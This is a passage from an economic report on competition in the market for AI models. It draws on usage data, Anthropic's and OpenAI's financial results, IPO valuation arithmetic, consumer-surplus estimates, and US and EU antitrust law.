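Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how businesses buy AI to use in their own software. They used daily figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to hundreds of models, and company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and programming made up nearly half of their recent usage. Azure's customers are probably more established, but Azure did not sell Anthropic's or Google's models during the study.

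One study tracked usage of each new model and the five most popular other models for 20 days before and after its release to see where the new model's usage came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's and Google's models barely fell. Two fast, cheap models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, grew quickly without a visible drop in usage of other models. The method cannot follow individual customers and could miss slower shifts.

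Rapid turnover among models therefore need not mean fierce competition among developers. The top ten models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its usage, and none of them had existed in February. Turnover has stayed fast since then. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models on a gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company. Some of this turnover is customers moving from one Claude model to the next, but the leading developer also changed, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each leading OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

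Some customers keep using an old model even when switching is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests this may be because testing a replacement is expensive, because companies have built their software around the old model, or because models differ in ways customers care about. If testing is expensive, a developer can overcharge its existing customers even when a rival's model is just as good, but if the models really differ, those customers are paying for something they value.

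Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to price. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, so the researchers could compare sales of that model across companies on the same day, after allowing for each seller's usual popularity. Usage was about 1.1% lower when the price was 1% higher. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper sellers.

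A monopolist would care instead about how much total usage would fall if all AI became more expensive. Demirer and colleagues expect this response to be much smaller in the short run than the response to one seller's price rise, because many customers who leave one seller go to another. If a 1% price rise cuts total usage by less than 1%, a monopolist could raise its price, collect more revenue and spend less on computing. On this evidence, competition is keeping AI cheaper than a monopolist would want.

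Customers respond more to price changes over longer periods. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, while paid usage grew 52-fold. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.2, and a monopolist charging everyone the same price would capture about a quarter of the surplus. But better models and the spread of AI agents caused much of the growth, so the true elasticity is probably lower, which would make the most profitable markup higher.

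### Using several suppliers, and doing without the best one

In the Azure records, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later. Most of these companies still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. The share is a rough guide to bargaining power because it includes companies that use two OpenAI models and leaves out companies that use one OpenAI model through Azure and buy Claude elsewhere.

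Software built for many users relies on more models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that apps commonly use several models at once. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), the smallest apps on its gateway mostly use one model, while most apps that make over a million requests use 11 or more.

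These customers often move work between models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in five of them changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between the two months. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, almost entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models.

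Most usage does not need the best model. Demirer and colleagues ranked models on an index of test scores and found that in December 2025, about 90% of usage went to models scoring 0.6 or less, while the best scored above 0.7. In *Model release exhaustion*, Tunguz calculated that during a week in August 2026, the models people used on OpenRouter scored about 23% below the best one available, weighted by usage, and cost about a fortieth as much per token as Anthropic's Fable 5.

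The price customers pay for AI also varies with the kind of work. In late 2025, they paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

In June 2026, export controls took Fable 5, a leading model, off the market for three weeks, and customers had to do without it. When it came back on 1 July, daily usage on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Many earlier users may have settled on something else, though Vercel's figures do not prove this, because a few returning teams could account for most of the usage.

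### How market shares have moved

ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites reportedly fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026. The figures come from an essay by the Chinese writer 防冷涂的腊 (2026), *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放* ("Winner takes all, or a hundred flowers?"). The essay gives no source for them, and *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a June policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that data on market shares are difficult to obtain, so there is little reason to trust the figures to the decimal place.

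Studies of business spending also show OpenAI losing market share. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed executives at 495 American companies in November 2025. It estimated that OpenAI's share of their spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%, according to ZDNET's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance*.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
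|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites, May 2025 | 76.4% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Visits to chatbot websites, May 2026 | 52.7% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| American companies' spending on models, 2023 | 50% | 12% | – |
| American companies' spending on models, 2025 | 27% | 40% | – |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 12.8% | 29.8% | 10.7% |

Another investment firm, a16z, got a very different result from its survey of large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of their spending at about 56%, although it too shows Anthropic and Google gaining at OpenAI's expense. The surveys differ on who is ahead, but they show that an early lead did not keep customers from leaving.

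Website visits don't measure revenue. A free user's visit counts as much as a subscriber's, and a business that calls a model from its own software never visits the website. Google can also give Gemini away to protect its search business. Willison cites Financial Times figures for summer 2026 in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, though Claude had about a sixth of ChatGPT's website traffic in May.

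### Whether Anthropic's premium shows monopoly power

In July 2026, Anthropic received 65.1% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times the average across all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June. For coding agents, the gateway's largest use, it received more than 80% of spending. These figures cover only requests that pass through Vercel's gateway, although TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* treats them as revenue across the industry. They leave out chatbot subscriptions and customers who buy directly from a developer. Vercel also values every request at the list price, so the figures don't reflect any discounts.

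The 4.4 figure overstates how much more Anthropic charges for similar work, because Anthropic doesn't sell a very cheap model. Its cheapest, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth. When OpenAI sells more of GPT-5-Nano, Anthropic's premium rises even if no price changes. Claude Opus 4.8, the model gateway customers spent the most on, was cheaper per output token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on PitchBook's July list.

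Customers could leave Anthropic by changing one line of code, so those who stayed presumably thought its models were worth the money. According to PitchBook, a cheap model may be a poor substitute partly because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so retrying helps less than its success rate suggests.

Rivals reached this part of the market quickly. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, open-weight models released in June and July, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and customers bought them for difficult work. The four largest closed developers' combined share of spending fell to 89% in July, after seven months at 93% or more. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models took 14% of spending in August, up from under 4% in June.

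SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then cut their prices for businesses roughly in half. Anthropic told investors that its cuts had taken about $600 million off its revenue growth. A monopolist would have no reason to cut prices if that lowered its revenue, since any extra usage would add to its costs. But the $600 million may leave out sales that the lower prices brought in.

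This looks more like a premium for quality than monopoly power, but the premium has outlasted individual models. Anthropic received over 60% of spending through the gateway in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, while customers replaced most of the models they were using. Anthropic seems to have renewed a temporary advantage several times, perhaps partly because customers were reluctant to test alternatives.

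Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can also limit prices without winning many customers. If Anthropic halves its price to stop a customer from leaving, the customer gains and Anthropic's market share stays the same. Market shares therefore understate how much customers benefit from having an alternative.

### Bargaining by the largest customers

On 12 July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained publicly that companies pay for AI twice, first in fees and then in the knowledge they give away whenever they let a developer's model work on their code and data. 虎嗅网's *AI抢了谁的蛋糕？* (2026) ("Whose cake did AI take?") notes that Microsoft has invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and uses its models in Office. Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, went further, saying that customers were buying tokens that create no value.

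Neither man is neutral, because Microsoft sells access to many developers' models and Palantir had just announced a product with Nvidia that lets companies run open-weight models on their own hardware. Customers as a whole were not leaving. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion in the spring to more than $60 billion in July. The complaints could still have worked as a bargaining tactic, because a supplier that fears losing a large customer may offer better terms in private.

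Microsoft has real alternatives because it develops its own models and its Azure cloud service offers models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Azure added Anthropic's models after the period that Demirer and colleagues studied. This range helps customers who want to compare models, but not a company that has already decided on Claude. Demirer and colleagues found that a closed model costs almost the same wherever a customer buys it. The developer sets the price in its contracts with the cloud companies, so the three sellers of Claude do not compete on its price.

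Few customers are large enough to bargain as Microsoft can. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year, according to the report that Willison quotes. Even if those customers accounted for all $65 billion of its revenue, they would spend an average of about $11 million each, and losing an average one would reduce revenue by less than 0.02%.

Building a system also suits large companies best. In a study of French firms described by MIT FutureTech, firms that developed their own AI tended to be larger than those that bought it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 only about one in eight of the large companies on Vercel's gateway ran even one open-weight model in their products. The option of switching to such a model may still have helped the others negotiate.

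A very large customer could keep some bargaining power even against a monopolist that needed the customer to reach users. Suppose an office software company would earn $10 billion a year with the leader's AI and $8 billion with a follower's, and that the company and the leader split the gain from a deal equally. The gain is $2 billion, so the leader gets $1 billion. If there were no follower and the company could earn only $3 billion without AI, the gain would be $7 billion. The leader would get $3.5 billion and the company would keep $6.5 billion.

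The leader could improve its bargaining position by selling office software itself. Suppose that without a deal, the leader would earn $4 billion this way and the company would be left with only $1 billion. A deal would then add $5 billion, and if they split that gain equally, the leader would get $6.5 billion of the $10 billion total. In May 2026, OpenAI set up a company to place engineers inside other businesses and rebuild their systems around AI, with a planned investment of more than $4 billion, 防冷涂的腊 reports. Customers that let OpenAI do this may find it harder to leave.

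### From a contested market to an uncontested one

Some of what these studies measure would probably carry over to a market with one dominant developer, where customers would still differ greatly in how much they needed the best AI. In late November 2026, closed models handled about 22% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took in nearly three-quarters of the money, so customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for other models. A dominant leader would face no competition for the hardest of this work, while simpler work could stay cheap. Today's spending does not measure how much more customers would pay for the hard work, because competition limits what developers can charge.

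The switching figures would not carry over to a market where the leading developer had no close rival. Teams can move a quarter of their work in a month because several developers sell something suitable. When Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks, its users could still buy Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the episode does not show what they would have paid without a close substitute. The OECD also warns that switching costs could rise as companies connect AI agents more deeply to their computer systems, and that a developer could favour some large companies by giving only them access to its best models.

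The nearest precedent is the period after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 remained the most capable model for about a year, by the measure that Demirer and colleagues use, but Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had half of the business market in 2023. Many companies were still experimenting then, and GPT-4 could do few jobs without close supervision, so they lost little by choosing a weaker model. OpenAI also had reason to expect rivals soon and to keep its prices low while it attracted users. A developer whose AI could replace whole departments, and which expected to stay ahead for years, would have much less reason to keep its prices low.

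## Company accounts and share prices: what developers keep and what investors expect

Anthropic can charge more than its rivals, but it pays most of the money to the companies that supply its computing power. Its accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. OpenAI is still private, but journalists have obtained some of the financial results it gives its investors.

### What the developers earn

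The table shows both companies' results for July to September 2026, which Dina (2026) compares in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's final figures are slightly higher than the ones it gave investors in October.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
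| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted results exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, charitable donations. OpenAI's share-based pay came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue soars nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still growing").

The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. On some similar sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it keeps. The difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue but does not affect either company's profit.

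Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company attributing the loss to $2 billion of donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Anthropic said this short-term capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If the long contracts were a third cheaper (an invented figure), getting the same capacity through them would have raised Anthropic's adjusted margin from 15% to 24% and saved it about $1.7 billion, which instead went to suppliers of scarce computing power.

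Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of the business. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense. This expense made up $21.9 billion of the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, despite a net loss of more than $80 billion.

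Anthropic's operating results also include the costs of both serving today's customers and developing future models. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, the third quarter's revenue would leave $7.5 billion to cover research, staff and sales. Anthropic could therefore report much higher profits if it stopped developing new models, but only until followers caught up, whereas a developer with no followers could stop and keep those profits for years.

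Customers have taken some of the gains through lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the $600 million Anthropic gave up between the second and third quarters included general price cuts and discounts in individual contracts. A few customers are large enough to bargain hard. Patience reports that two of them supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $1.6 billion each, so losing either would hurt Anthropic far more than losing an average large customer.

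### What their suppliers earn

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) ("Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure reaches $9.9 billion, 58% of revenue"). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing. This spending has therefore fallen relative to revenue over the long run, which favours the developer, even though it rose in the latest quarter.

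OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for the quarter. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than its total revenue.

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That profit was 56% of its revenue and 2.4 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

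AI users' payments to those two developers cannot account for all that money. Much of it comes from cloud companies that use borrowed money and profits from their other businesses to buy chips for years of future use. If a cloud company buys a chip for $40,000 and rents it out for five years, Nvidia, at its average margin, makes about $22,500 on the day of the sale, while the cloud company needs those five years to earn back the price. If demand for AI collapses in the second year, Nvidia keeps its profit and the cloud company bears the loss. Nvidia's profit is therefore partly a share of gains that other companies expect but have not yet received.

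Developers are trying to weaken Nvidia's position. Anthropic runs some of its models on chips that Google and Broadcom designed. OpenAI and Broadcom announced a chip of their own in June, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026) ("Anthropic's $30 trillion narrative"). But cheaper chips would raise a developer's profit only if competition did not force it to pass the savings on to customers.

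Anthropic's long contracts also put it in a weaker position than its suppliers. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments outside that total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If a rival's model drew them away, Anthropic would lose the revenue but still owe its suppliers. But if Anthropic moved far ahead of its rivals, the contracts would give it computing capacity that a follower might be unable to rent.

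### What users gain

Developers' profits are small compared with most estimates of what users gain. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated American consumers' surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024. The main developers' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion that year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a later estimate of the surplus, $172 billion a year by early 2026.

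Collis and Brynjolfsson offered people money to give up generative AI for a month. The amount varied from person to person, and the proportion who refused each amount gives a demand curve. The area under that curve is the average user's surplus, which came to $98 a month. Multiplying this by about 82 million adult users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion a year.

A few enthusiastic users can raise the average a great deal. Suppose 5% of users refuse the highest offer, $500. If they would accept slightly more than that, they add about $25 to the average. If their minimum is $2,000, they add $100 instead, which would raise an average of $98 to $173. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. In a 2019 study of free online services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers found that the typical person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines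 for a year, far more than most people could pay for them.

The surveys ask people to give up every AI product at once, so they measure the surplus from AI as a whole, not from one developer's models. If ChatGPT disappeared, most users would lose much less than $98 a month because they could switch to Claude or Gemini. The surveys also don't count harm to others, such as when an applicant loses a job to someone with an AI-written letter.

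They also leave out businesses, which supply most of Anthropic's revenue. A rough estimate for all customers can start from how strongly they respond to prices. If demand has a constant elasticity ε above 1, then

consumer surplus = spending/(ε − 1).

Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. If the price elasticity of demand is 2.2, the upper estimate from OpenRouter's price data, their customers would gain $90 billion a year. The gain would be $216 billion at an elasticity of 1.5 and more than $1 trillion at 1.1. Economists would need far better data on demand to choose among these figures.

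American consumers' estimated gains of $172 billion a year come to $43 billion a quarter. Anthropic's adjusted quarterly profit of $2.5 billion is about 5% of the two combined. Including the gains of businesses, foreign users and suppliers would lower that share, but if the surveys overstate consumers' gains threefold, it could be as high as 15%. Either figure is much closer to Nordhaus's 2% than to near-total capture. But both figures are for a developer that has strong rivals and spends heavily to stay ahead of them.

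### What share prices imply

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it could in principle show whether they expect a developer to become dominant. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price and $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

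If investors require a yearly return of r, and profits grow at a rate of g forever, a company's value is next year's profit divided by (r − g). Turning this around gives

next year's profit = value × (r − g).

At a 5% return with no growth, $1.75 trillion corresponds to a profit of $88 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for $2.2 trillion and compares the result with a gross world product of about $120 trillion.

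| Required return | Growth of profits | Next year's profit | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $110 billion | 0.09% |
| 8% | 3% | $110 billion | 0.09% |
| 10% | 3% | $154 billion | 0.13% |
| 10% | 0% | $220 billion | 0.18% |
| 12% | 0% | $264 billion | 0.22% |

Anthropic earns far less than these amounts. Its adjusted operating profit is currently about $10 billion at an annual rate, so investors must expect much larger profits later. If they required a 10% return, received nothing for ten years and then received profits that grew by 3% a year, those profits would have to start at about $400 billion a year. That would be 0.24% of gross world product if the world economy also grew by 3% a year. If AI had made the world economy ten times that size by then, the share would be about 0.02%.

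In a more detailed calculation, PitchBook found that the $965 billion valuation Anthropic received in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Scaling that revenue in proportion to a $2.2 trillion valuation gives roughly $790 billion to $1 trillion, or 12 to 15 times the present rate. That revenue would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in history but would still be less than 1% of gross world product.

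### Why a low valuation is weak evidence

A share price averages over many possible outcomes, so these figures do not show that investors have ruled out near-total capture. Suppose a dominant Anthropic would make $12 trillion a year, a tenth of today's gross world product. If investors required a 10% return and expected 3% annual growth, it would be worth $171 trillion. A 1.3% chance of reaching that position immediately would justify the whole $2.2 trillion, even if the company were worthless in every other case.

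Investors might also expect to keep only a small part of such a fortune. The government might tax or seize it, or Anthropic might sell more shares to pay for data centres, which would give much of the profit to future shareholders. If it increased its share count by 6% a year, about the size of its November sale, today's shareholders would own 56% of the company after ten years. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

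Transformative AI would probably also raise interest rates. People who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save, while companies would want to borrow more to build factories and data centres. Higher rates make a distant profit worth less today. Investors may also care less about an extra dollar in a future where almost everything is cheap.

The next table shows how much these reasons could matter. Each row keeps the assumptions above it and adds one more.

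| Assumption | Value today if Anthropic becomes dominant | Highest chance consistent with $2.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Investors keep the whole $12 trillion a year | $171 trillion | 1.3% |
| Taxes, seizure and new shareholders take 80% | $34 trillion | 6% |
| The required return rises from 10% to 15%, with growth still at 3% | $20 trillion | 11% |
| The profits begin in ten years | $4.9 trillion | 45% |

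The same share price is thus compatible with a maximum chance of about 1% or about 45%. The true chance should be lower than the maximum in each row, since Anthropic would be worth something even if it didn't become dominant. These chances are for Anthropic alone. If investors thought four developers were equally likely to dominate, the chance that one of them would succeed could be four times as high. Share prices are evidence that investors do not confidently expect Anthropic both to take nearly everything within a few years and to let its shareholders keep it.

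### How unsettled expectations are

Investors changed their minds about Anthropic's value several times in a few weeks. Bankers had suggested $2 trillion in October, while some investors thought $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion more likely. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78, but it then settled on $83. The price fell to about $82 in the following week, then passed $110 on 1 December, adding roughly $500 billion to the company's value. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes this rise to Anthropic's inclusion in a large stock index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, regardless of a company's prospects.

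Pejic argues that only Anthropic and Google are still serious contenders. Building leading models takes enormous investment, and Anthropic can now raise it from the public. Google has its own chips, cloud service and profitable search business. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic and has less revenue, and Pejic doubts that it could sell shares to the public at close to its latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion. A lower price would bring in less cash and damage investors' confidence.

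OpenAI could remain a strong competitor. Its revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter, and its loss shrank as a share of revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already raised the first $11 billion of its new funding and attributes the company's recovery to better models, lower prices and AI agents. Even if Pejic is right, two strong developers could compete hard enough to leave most of the surplus with customers. Google would also profit from Anthropic's success, because Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud service.

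Other companies' shares fell sharply that autumn. The cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN lost more than 30% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). In early October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Investors also worried about borrowing costs and whether the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

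A fall of this size can happen even if investors expect AI to create as much value as before. Suppose they require a 9% return from a company whose profits they expect to grow by 5% a year, a gap of four percentage points. If higher interest rates raise the required return to 10.3%, the gap widens to 5.3 points and the company loses about a quarter of its value, even though its expected profits are the same. Investors may also have decided that customers will keep more of the surplus, or that developers will keep more of it and chipmakers less. Share prices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

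## Law and public policy: antitrust, taxes and pledges to share profits

Governments can reduce a dominant developer's share of the gains by making it charge less or by taking part of its profit. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, serves the first purpose. But courts in the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, do not treat a high price as an offence.

### What American law allows a monopolist to do

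Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to "monopolize" any part of trade. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court explained that a firm with a monopoly breaks this law only if it gained or kept that monopoly by something other than a superior product, business skill or luck. A developer that won every customer because its AI was the best could therefore, under Section 2, charge a law firm $100 for a contract check that costs $5 to run.

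In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon gave its competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that charging monopoly prices is "an important element of the free-market system", because the chance to charge them, "at least for a short period", encourages firms to take risks and innovate. He added that even a monopolist can usually choose whom to deal with.

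The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint pass with the fourth, although the pass had been profitable, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court held the owner liable, but in *Trinko* it described the case as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law.

A developer that sold its best model to competitors and then cut them off would thus run more legal risk than one that never sold it to them. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, argues that dominant technology firms use openness to grow and then close their systems, according to a summary by PYMNTS. An *Aspen* claim might succeed against such a firm if the firm gave up profit to hurt its rivals. A leader that kept its best AI to itself from the beginning would probably be safe,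 so the rule gives a cautious leader a reason never to open its system.

American law is stricter about conduct that shuts competitors out, such as exclusive contracts, and about mergers that may substantially lessen competition. It is less clear whether the law would stop a leader from buying most of the world's AI chips, as Davidson imagined. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the higher log prices had caused the larger firm to sell its lumber at a loss, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. A leader that earned more from each chip than anyone else could outbid every rival without losing money.

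### Excessive prices in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant firms from imposing "unfair" prices. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice set out a two-step test. A regulator first compares the price with the cost. If the gap is excessive, it then asks whether the price is unfair in itself or in comparison with competing products.

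Suppose the developer of the $100 contract check spends $30 billion on research and sells a billion checks. Including research, each check costs $35, so the price is nearly three times the cost. A regulator might call that excessive, but if the developer was far ahead, there would be no competing product to compare the price with. The developer could also argue that the price reflects what the check is worth to the customer, and that it must recover the cost of failed research.

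The European Commission rarely brings cases over excessive prices. It opened one against the drug company Aspen Pharmacare in 2017, and in 2021 the company agreed to cut its prices for six cancer medicines by 73% on average. Those medicines had lost their patents decades earlier, so Aspen could not defend the prices as a reward for recent research, a defence that a developer of new AI could use.

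European judges are also more willing to make a dominant firm deal with others. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice limited this duty to products or services a rival cannot do without. In *Android Auto* (2025), it dropped that condition for a platform that the owner had built for other companies to use. A model sold to software companies resembles such a platform more than a model kept in-house does, so in Europe too, it is harder to force a developer to share its best AI if it keeps that AI for itself.

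### How long the cases take

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld the break-up, May 1911 | 4.5 years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up took effect, January 1984 | 9.1 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Judge approved limits on its conduct, November 2002 | 4.5 years |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Judge ordered data sharing and banned exclusive contracts, September 2025 | 4.9 years |
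| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Lawyers were still arguing over the remedy in November 2025 | More than 2.8 years |

The Google search antitrust case took almost five years from complaint to remedy. By comparison, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's main estimate. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the complaint, and when Judge Amit Mehta chose a remedy, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become a new source of competition. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, which did not exist when the case began.

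Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, concluded that the United States needs forward-looking rules. Bill Baer once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. Their later article, *Too little, too late*, argues that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* notes that regulators also find it hard to challenge acquisitions long after companies complete them. For example, the US government sued Facebook in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost in November 2025, when a judge ruled that the company, by then called Meta, was not a monopoly.

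How much the delay matters depends on how long the monopoly would otherwise last. A five-year antitrust case would come too late to affect a two-year monopoly, which followers would already have ended, but it could still remove three-quarters of a monopoly that would have lasted 20 years. Delay is dangerous when a short lead becomes permanent. In Davidson's growth equation, the larger economy went from 60% to 98% of output in 20 months, so after five years there would be no competitors left for a remedy to protect.

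Even a late judgment can cost a lawbreaker money, since American customers can sue for three times their losses from an illegal monopoly. But they cannot recover anything from a developer that simply charged high prices for a better product.

### Inquiries under way

American antitrust officials have so far focused on the ties between AI developers and their computing suppliers. Wheeler (2024), in *AI we need both competition and safety*, reported that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were investigating these ties. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on them, which accused nobody of breaking the law. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, published by Tech Policy Press, says the report explains how cloud companies' investments bind AI developers to the firms they might otherwise displace. The article also mentions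 reported FTC scrutiny of Microsoft's cloud and AI business.

These ties have since grown. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several of Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares when it went public, with Google buying about $10 billion worth and Broadcom $1 billion. Such stakes can weaken competition even if they carry no votes. If Google owned a hypothetical 10% of Anthropic and a cheaper Gemini took $100 of profit from Claude, Google would bear $10 of that loss.

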